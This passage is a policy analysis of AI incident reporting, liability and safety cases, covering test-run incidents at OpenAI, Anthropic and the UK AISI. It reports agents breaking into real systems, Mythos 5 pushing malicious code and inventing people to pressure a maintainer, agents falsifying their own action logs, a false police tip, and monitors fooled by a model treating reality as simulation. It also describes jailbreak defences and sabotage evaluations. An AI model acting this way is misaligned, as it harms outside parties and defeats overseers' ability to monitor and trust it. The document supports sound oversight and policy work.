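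A rule-maker could learn several things here that were absent from the policies. Many of the policies' duties apply when a developer releases a model or finds that it has crossed a capability threshold, but the model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The danger came from a dangerous-capability evaluation, which the policies encourage, and good elicitation had required weaker safeguards. OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, which made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So a sensible rule might require testers to check that a task has a solution, or to give agents an acceptable way to give up.

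METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. Developers who investigate an incident from such logs need a second copy that the agents can't access.

### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

AISI's incident began in the same month and also involved a cybersecurity test. The institute was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. On the morning of July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour.

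According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so the attempted attack was a near miss, although AISI calls the whole episode an incident. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin for avoiding harm was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

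AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing anything. The two organisations removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. AISI published its account on August 4, a week after the discovery.

That account included the number of runs. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, but the breakdown by model is much more informative than the total. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none. Forty-three runs is a small sample, and if the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 could be from about 11% to 35%. They were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

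After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which it thought its models could have reached the internet, Fortune reported. On July 30, Anthropic announced three break-ins to real organisations. These involved six runs, or about 0.004% of those searched. AISI's rate for Mythos 5 is about 5,000 times as high, but AISI had given every run internet access and set a task that was sometimes impossible as worded. Most of Anthropic's runs probably never offered a comparable opportunity. A useful count of exposure should therefore include only the runs in which the failure could have happened.

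The count can also be wrong. Anthropic later explained that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Its staff came across them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, a break-in from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found nothing else as serious.

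Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the real internet was a simulation. After more work, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on a model's stated beliefs. Companies that report quickly will sometimes get the cause wrong. To deal with this, aviation investigators publish a preliminary account of the facts and leave the cause for a later report. A rule for AI could similarly set separate deadlines for the facts and the cause.

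### Two investigations of the same transcripts

On October 23 AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the attack on the open-source project. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, and a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. AISI was also sharing the material with METR for a third review.

Both teams replayed the episode in simulation and changed what the model knew. Their results appear to conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that in the replays covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time from early points, but only 13% of the time after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI added up to 16 pieces of information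 indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and the model kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The likely explanation is that AISI's replays started just before the model submitted the malicious code, when the plan was well under way. Anthropic found much the same at that stage. In replays from the middle or end of the attack, the model stopped on its own 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. This gives rule-makers a reason to favour monitoring that can interrupt a run early over reviewing transcripts afterwards.

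The investigations also revealed a weakness in monitoring. Anthropic tested its newer offline monitors on its Mythos 5 incident, in which the model had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and found that they would have missed it. The model's reasoning led the monitor to misclassify the setting as simulated. A reporting rule that relies on such monitors would therefore miss some of the most serious cases, and the developer could honestly report that it had found nothing.

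Newer Anthropic models began the attack less often in the company's replays, between 0% and 13% of the time. AISI cautioned that this might be because they were more suspicious that they were being tested.

In its report, AISI put some of the blame on its own choices. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Impossible tasks had contributed to the Hugging Face break-in too, and in Anthropic's January incident the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Impossible tasks do not fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents in AISI's test misbehaved even with correct instructions. But three organisations had encountered versions of the same hazard,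 and the pattern became visible only when all three published.

A reporting duty limited to AI developers would not have fully covered these two cases. The UK incident happened at a government institute, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built.

### Was the disclosure owed or chosen?

Most of what the public learned came from information that companies and AISI chose to publish. By July 2026, laws in California and the European Union required developers to report certain serious incidents to officials, but confidential notices don't inform the public as published technical reports do. Hugging Face said it would contact affected customers as required, and it chose to publish much more. AISI said it published so that others could learn from its experience.

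OpenAI had less choice about disclosing than its statements suggest. Hugging Face had already described the attack in public and gone to law enforcement, so keeping quiet would have been a large risk once OpenAI had made the connection. The case is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have volunteered the May observation if no break-in had followed. Anthropic's case is better evidence of willingness to disclose, because the company searched for failures and published them, though its customers and regulators would probably have asked anyway after OpenAI's announcement.

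Members of Congress who sought details found the voluntary system frustrating. In an August 10 letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked Anthropic to release its logs and supply a timeline for each incident by August 24. A follow-up letter from the same office complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23, and noted that OpenAI had already published its full report.

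Another dispute was about notifying the people affected by an incident. In October Anthropic disclosed that during a test one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny noted that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A company can plausibly ask for several weeks to write a technical report, but a delay in telling detectives that a tip is false is much harder to justify.

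### Disclosure invites liability

By early August, The Record was reporting that the disclosures had raised questions about liability. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit came less than three months after OpenAI's full report. OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet in late May could help a lawyer argue that the attack was foreseeable.

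The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Both agencies may have good reasons to act, but other developers can now see that a candid record of a failure may end up with an investigator. This strengthens the old legal advice, described by Casper and his colleagues, not to write failures down.

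A company could have a strong incentive to stay silent about a near miss that only it knows about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting the event carries a 20% chance of a suit that would cost $50 million, for an expected cost of $10 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the event comes out anyway. Silence is cheaper unless being caught would cost more than $200 million. Legislators can change this by raising the penalty for concealment or by protecting companies that report from suits. If protection cut the chance of a suit after a report from 20% to 2%, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough to make reporting cheaper.

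There is a case for keeping liability as it is. The prospect of a suit gives developers a reason to prevent incidents, and a court can compel them to hand over documents they would never volunteer. Hugging Face had to rebuild systems and replace credentials because of another company's test. Any protection that blocked its claim for damages would leave it to bear those costs so that others could learn from the incident.

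### Three kinds of protection and what they cost

With a confidential channel, companies would report to an official or an industry body that did not publish their names. This would help with events that no outsider noticed, but customers and researchers couldn't check the reports. Anonymity would also be hard to maintain, more so than in aviation, because the United States has thousands of flight crews and only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone who followed the news in July could have named the company behind an anonymous report of agents breaking into a model-sharing site.

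Limited immunity would copy the FAA's waiver. Under the same conditions, OpenAI could have reported the May observation without fear of a penalty, but the attack on Hugging Face would not have been protected because it caused real damage, which is roughly where the line should be. The main danger is that a developer reports a known hazard, does nothing about it and then claims protection when somebody gets hurt. A 2005 US medical law partly addresses this problem. Litigants mostly cannot obtain the reports that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations, but they can still obtain patients' ordinary medical records. An equivalent for AI could protect the analysis a company wrote for the reporting system while leaving its logs and emails available to a court. The protection would need an act of Congress to bind state prosecutors and private plaintiffs as well as federal agencies.

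The remaining option is for companies to report to an independent recipient, as pilots do to NASA. METR and AISI have both done part of this job, and both depend on the companies' goodwill, as METR acknowledged in its August report. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic released a model without submitting it to AISI for the first time. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. Whatever the reason for the gap, a recipient that can lose access to models has a motive to be lenient with the companies that provide it.

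Companies can agree to better terms without a new law. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the company's four incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. This is considerably more access than METR had at OpenAI, but the company under investigation still chose to grant it. A body with the transportation board's powers would not have to negotiate for access. It would need public money, security clearances and staff who can read thousands of very long transcripts. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents for that task, and described them as often unreliable.

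### What companies have agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The agreement gives members a private channel for warnings, which United lacked in 1974, and a company may be readier to warn its competitors than to warn the FTC. But the agreement does not require members to tell the public, and regulators can't see what members share. Anthropic says that OpenAI's public announcement prompted it to begin its search in July.

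Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The promise to share alerts would probably not cover an event like OpenAI's May observation, which looked minor until July. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Google and Meta were already members of the Forum when it announced its agreement.

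## Published safety cases

An incident report usually describes an assumption that has already failed. A safety case for OpenAI's July 2026 hacking tests would have had to state beforehand the assumption that agents could not reach each other or the internet. The team that had seen agents do both in May might then have objected.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that, if true, show the system meets the objective. The evidence supports those claims. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the system, which safeguards are running and any other assumptions the developer makes.

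In a safety case, a developer has to explain why passing the tests in its frontier safety policy means that the risk is acceptable. Running every test is not enough, because a model could pass them all and still be dangerous. Until the developer explains this convincingly, reviewers treat the system as unsafe.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. At the time, regulators in energy, chemicals and transport mostly enforced design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules gave companies little reason to think about the safety of a whole system. Safety cases later spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars. In nuclear power and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a licence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge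 that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, though most practitioners believe they do.

### Inability, control and trustworthiness

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes the main arguments a developer can make that a model will not cause a particular harm. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument is that it could not do so with the safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument is that it could cause the harm but would consistently choose not to.

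Inability is the simplest of these arguments to make, and developers largely relied on it in 2024, but it no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough. A control argument is only as strong as the safeguards it relies on. Trustworthiness is the hardest to support, because the developer needs to know how a model behaves when it does not suspect it is being tested.

### An inability case for cyberattacks

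Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and at AISI, wrote a template for an inability case about hacking. The example below is a much smaller version with invented results. The developer's main claim is that releasing the model will not raise the risk of cyberattacks to an unacceptable level, because the model cannot help attackers enough. Four further claims support it.

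| Claim | Support | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The easiest route to serious harm is a non-expert who uses the model to attack infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could | Advice from security experts | An easier route that the experts missed |
| 2. Anyone able to do that could also solve capture-the-flag challenges at an apprentice's level | Experts compare the challenges with real attacks | Real systems that are easier to break into than the challenges |
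| 3. Non-experts with the model solve 15% of the challenges, and apprentices without it solve 40% | A trial with 40 challenges | Too few participants, or faulty scoring |
| 4. Nobody will get much better results from the model while it is on sale | Testers removed its refusals and tried several sets of tools | A better setup that someone finds after release |

The fourth claim is the most likely to fail, because users can keep finding ways to improve the model's performance for as long as it is on sale, long after the testers' few weeks with it. An improvement of 33 percentage points, the gap between Apollo's two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, would take the non-experts from 15% to 48%, well above the apprentices. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers allow for about a year of expected improvement in tools and prompts, and write a new safety case once actual improvement exceeds that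 allowance.

The template also covers new kinds of attack that nobody has thought to test for. The developer would provide evidence that it monitors for such attacks, would revise the safety case if it found one, and could respond effectively. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim of no risk, without an argument connecting the two. That argument would be hard to make, because monitoring may detect a new attack only after it has done damage.

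After GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's hardest range, developers of the most capable models can no longer make a credible inability case about hacking. They would have to rely on control or trustworthiness instead.

### How confident can anyone be?

An argument that depends on several plausible claims can be fairly weak. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the four claims above, and the claims are independent, its confidence that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If one claim failed, the model might still be safe, but the safety case would no longer show that it is.

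Working from a numerical objective is even harder. Buhl and colleagues give the example of defining unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Showing with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that a system was below that limit would require running it for about 30 million years without such an event. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative standard ("no unacceptable risk") because they thought a number would imply a rigour that nobody could yet achieve. With a qualitative standard, however, a company and its regulator can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough.

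### Proposals to require them

Buhl and colleagues see safety cases as a complement to frontier safety policies. A policy covers all of a company's most capable models, while a safety case covers one system. The safety case can document that the developer followed its policy for that system, but it must also justify the policy, for instance by explaining why a model below the capability thresholds is safe to release.

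A regulator's main alternative to safety cases is to prescribe specific tests and safeguards. Such rules are easier to enforce consistently and easier for outsiders to check. But they may soon be out of date, and a company has little reason to do more than they require. With safety cases, the developer has to work out which precautions are adequate, which makes sense when it knows far more about the technology than the regulator. But the regulator needs enough expertise to recognise a bad argument, and it has more room to do a company favours. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the regulator could start by collecting safety cases without any power to block a release, and gain that power if evidence of serious risk appeared.

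In August 2024, AISI announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, and that November it published the cyber template with GovAI. AISI called the template a proof of concept and noted that a full case might also argue that the company has a good safety culture and properly trained staff. In February 2025, it released papers on how safety cases could help developers implement their policies.

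In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, a January paper from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) proposed that frontier safety policies include a commitment to produce safety cases. Developers would produce one at least before further development, internal use and release. They would strengthen their safeguards whenever a case was weak, and ideally would not proceed until it showed that the system was safe. Pistillo also wanted an agreed list of precursor capabilities, the abilities a model would develop on the way to a dangerous capability, so that all developers' cases would address the same things.

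Pistillo considered the objection that companies may fail to write convincing safety cases and go ahead anyway. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had put their chance of producing high-assurance safety cases at less than 20%, and thought they were unlikely to pause if they couldn't. Pistillo replied that even an imperfect argument would help to justify and improve a policy, and that companies could phase in the commitment to act on the result.

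Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley wanted a stricter rule. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, along with reasons for believing them, and have outside experts review both. For a model that already exists, they list three assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
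- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

Forecasting the dangers of a future model takes seven more, including that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the first three assumptions for misuse by people. For example, a developer can give its testers a model without safety training and let them modify it, which is more access than most attackers would get. Justifying the assumptions is much harder when the model itself is the danger, because it might find a route no human has considered or do badly on tests on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development if a developer cannot justify its assumptions. By their own account, developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions well, so strict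 enforcement would probably stop some projects at once. A regulator that thought this too drastic could require the declaration and the outside review without the automatic halt.

Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance specialists at the University of York, make the more basic criticism that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model that already exists. In other industries, engineers start the safety case before they build the system and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and a bird-strike test is only part of the argument. A safety case that begins after development can easily become what the field calls "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

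This is a good argument for starting earlier, but the comparison with engines has limits. Engineers know what each part of an engine is for, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. They still make some relevant decisions, such as whether to keep dangerous biology out of the training data, and a safety case could cover those from the start.

### Anthropic's safeguards report

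Pistillo noted in January 2025 that no frontier developer had published a safety case. Anthropic came close to publishing one that May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its policy called ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed these safeguards but could not rule it out. Anthropic could not argue that the model was unable to help with weapons (an inability argument), so it argued that its safeguards would contain the risk (a control argument).

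Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) claims that the safeguards met the company's own standard, which required them to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, but the company had still written the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance.

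The argument has three main steps. First, a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Second, getting those answers would usually take a universal jailbreak that does not make the model much less capable. Third, such jailbreaks would be hard to find, and Anthropic would notice and fix them quickly. Anthropic expected one to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten.

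The evidence for the third step came partly from a public challenge. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen prompts and answers. Of the 339 participants who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, and they took about 50 hours on average. In a simulation of its response to new jailbreaks, Anthropic retrained its classifiers on variations of known attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

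Anthropic also ran a small trial to test whether a jailbreak would be useful, asking 24 novices to plan how to obtain a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might reduce a model's usefulness less.

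The challenge is weaker evidence than the 50-hour figure suggests. It tested earlier classifiers, and those protecting Opus 4 were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests. In addition, the challenge concerned chemical weapons, while Opus 4's classifiers at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but a reader has to compare its two documents to notice that the weapons differed. Automated tests of the new classifiers were encouraging. Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, and the classifiers blocked either the prompt or the model's answer in 99.7% of the resulting examples.

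The conclusion depends most on the first step. Suppose a jailbreak is available on one day in five, independently from day to day. An attacker who needs help throughout a 30-day project would have it on only about six days. But an attacker who needs only one session would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one day in the month when a jailbreak was available, or a 96% chance if one were available on one day in ten. Real jailbreaks would probably keep working for several days at a time, which would lower these chances somewhat. Anthropic thought short sessions were less likely to be enough, but said that it had no confident view on this and could offer less assurance if short sessions were enough.

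Anthropic withheld its detailed reasons for preferring that assumption. Its policy required a compelling case that it had mapped the threats sufficiently, but the public report says only that the details are internal. Anthropic also withheld the evidence that the safeguards would work on other companies' platforms. It had consulted Deloitte and SecureBio on the threats and paid outsiders to attack the safeguards, but its report names no outside reviewer of the overall argument, so no published review disputes it.

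A reasonable motive for withholding threat models is that a list of the most worrying routes to a weapon would help someone choose among them. But the threat models were the part of the argument that most needed an independent check.

### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic's next attempt at a safety case addressed harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented it as practice for cases that the company's policy would require for more capable models. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

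In the report itself, Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage risk as the risk that a misaligned model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk from Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". Three general claims support this:

- Opus 4 is unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
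- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The first two are inability claims and the third is about trustworthiness. Anthropic then went through nine routes to catastrophe, adding control arguments such as its monitoring of the model's work. The routes included hidden weaknesses in code, corrupted training data for later models and interference with decisions inside a government.

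One of the main tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it must complete without getting caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's full ability on this test. It also drew on audits of the model's behaviour and its similarity to earlier models. Anthropic did not give a probability for the overall risk because its staff did not understand the nine routes well enough to agree on a figure.

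### What METR disputed

METR began its official review in August, when Anthropic shared a full draft and a version showing the planned redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agrees that the risk was low but lists three significant and nine minor issues. An earlier version listed six significant and 17 minor ones.

Two of the significant issues concern Opus 4's written reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could hardly deceive its testers without first reasoning about it in text they could read. METR thought that training might have taught the model to hide a bad motive, or to recognise a test, with little or no written reasoning. If so, the absence of bad motives in the model's written reasoning would be weaker evidence that it had none, and the results of the behaviour audits would also be less reliable. One mistaken assumption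 can therefore weaken several arguments in a safety case at once.

The third significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. For example, how hard it would be to corrupt a later model's training data depends on Anthropic's precautions. METR did not think any of the three issues overturned the conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

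The most valuable finding came from a follow-up question and could not have been discovered from the draft report alone. METR had asked whether training had put any pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to keep the intention but stop writing it down. Anthropic at first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report.

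METR had hoped to interview several Anthropic employees to see whether their accounts matched the company's answers, but had managed only one interview by the time it published its review. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic had the right to look over the review before publication, though Anthropic made no changes. METR later got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which participating companies had no right to approve.

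Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the report. Like METR, it accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but questioned some of the evidence and arguments.

### Arguing towards a conclusion

An author who has to reach a set conclusion may unconsciously look for evidence that fits it. Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. However early safety case authors start, an existing draft policy or product schedule can still put pressure on them.

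Some researchers have suggested that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that industry authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected this method. In its review, METR did a similar job more simply by looking for places where the argument might fail.

Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that the company had kept the risk below a level set in advance. Avoiding that implication removes some of the pressure to reach a particular conclusion, but if a report only describes the risk, someone else must decide whether it is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made risk reports a regular part of its process. METR's external review of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, followed in March 2026 and examined two versions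 (METR, 2026).

### Other developers' documents

When Anthropic published the pilot, Bowman and colleagues knew of no complete case of this kind from another frontier developer. Google DeepMind's policy also refers to safety cases, as Feakins and colleagues note, but a policy provision does not contain an argument that outsiders can examine.

System cards contain some of the same material as safety cases, such as test results and descriptions of safeguards. But evidence is only part of a safety case. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored well below the threshold in OpenAI's protein test. A safety case would also have to explain why a model with that score could not give dangerous help, and what would change if someone gave it better tools.

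### What a regulator gains from a redacted case

A regulator can use a redacted safety case to find the most important assumptions and test them itself. For example, the argument in Anthropic's safeguards report depends on attackers needing prolonged help. To test this, a regulator could fund a trial comparing novices who have a model for one afternoon with novices who have it for a month. The trial would not require Anthropic's secret list of threats, though biosecurity experts would have to choose a safe task.

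A regulator can also use the public version to decide what to watch after release. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak but recognised that the bounty might fail if someone else would pay more, so it promised to look for jailbreaks on black markets. If the regulator found one on sale for $100,000, it would have a specific reason to reopen the safety case.

A redacted case is less useful when the missing text contains the reasons for an important assumption. In the sabotage report, Anthropic marked each cut in the text, and METR could compare the public and private versions. The company had removed details of how it trains its models and filters their data, how they differ between generations, and the status of some internal research. METR thought the redactions were justified, and said the only ones that affected its assessment concerned how much more computing power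 had gone into Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic then added a note to the public version explaining what information it had shared on these points.

A law could require the same arrangement, with marked cuts, full access for a reviewer and a public statement of which cuts affect the conclusion. Companies could still protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details from attackers. The regulator should also have the right to read the full version, since a reviewer chosen by the company may be reluctant to criticise it.

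Speed is a harder problem. By the time Anthropic published its analysis of Opus 4, it had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. A regulator that required a new six-month case for every model would delay releases or receive many of the cases too late. It could instead ask for one full case and, for each later model, a short update that lists which of the original assumptions still hold. The update for Sonnet 4.5 would have had to address at least one serious change, because Anthropic had noticed during the review that the newer model showed signs of recognising tests.

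## Anthropic's 2026 policy: risk reports, a public roadmap and outside review

Anthropic deals with the problem of speed by assessing its models together. In February 2026 it rewrote its frontier safety policy and committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, however many models it releases in between. The new policy, version 3, also removed the central promise of the earlier versions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

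Anthropic has amended version 3 four times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still listed as current on December 2. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to maintaining its existing safeguards, working towards published goals and explaining its reasoning. It thinks the industry should meet a higher standard, under which developers make a strong argument that their models will not contribute to a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard unconditionally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

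Anthropic still promises to delay models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, but only under certain conditions. It must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show it has contained the risk. Otherwise Anthropic may pause but has not promised to.

### What a risk report contains

A risk report sets out the threats Anthropic considered, the test results and safeguards for each model, and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve the report, but if its justification depends heavily on competitors imposing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

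The backward-looking part is probably the most useful to a regulator. Anthropic has to record where its safeguards differed from the previous report's description, reconsider decisions it made between reports to use powerful new models internally, and list the roadmap goals it missed. Later reports can therefore show that earlier claims were wrong.

The duty extends to some unreleased models, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This closes part of the gap exposed by the Hugging Face break-in, which was carried out mainly by a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system the company calls Model 2.

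Anthropic may remove material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from attackers. Under an amendment in effect since July, it must disclose each cut and try to give a brief reason. The amendment also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200 people, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the evidence. The change matters because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much.

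### When outsiders have to see it

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for an outside safety researcher to judge its conclusions. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its executives, the board or the trust can each decide that the omissions are too extensive. Since April the trust has also been able to request a review for any reason, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that it had not done so for the August report.

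The terms of a full review are good. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and the trust has to approve them. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days, and they may criticise anything, including the redactions, as long as they don't reveal confidential details. Roughly once a year, an outside party separately checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

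### Double what?

Anthropic will treat the automated-research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.

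Because progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the expected yearly growth. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training grows 3-fold in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined growth of 9-fold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, so the threshold is 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year.

The finding therefore depends heavily on the expected rate. Suppose a developer measures 30-fold growth in a year. That crosses the threshold if the developer had expected 5-fold growth, which sets the threshold at 25-fold, but not if it had expected 9-fold growth, which sets it at 81-fold. A developer that chooses its expected rate after seeing the result can usually get either finding.

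Anthropic gives the 9-fold figure only as an example, and the policy does not state the rate that the company expects. Under the original wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which fixed the period for comparison but not the growth rate. The closest thing to a public baseline is the trend in Anthropic's capability index, which rose about 13.6 points a year before Claude Opus 4.7, so double that rate would be about 27.2. But the policy does not adopt that figure as the baseline, and Anthropic would still have to show that AI had contributed little to the progress behind it.

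The July amendment also settled a case the earlier wording had left open. If AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slow down and the overall rate stays the same, the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue rather than speed up. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could take over most of the research without crossing it. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it changed the definition one week before the cut-off date for the August report.

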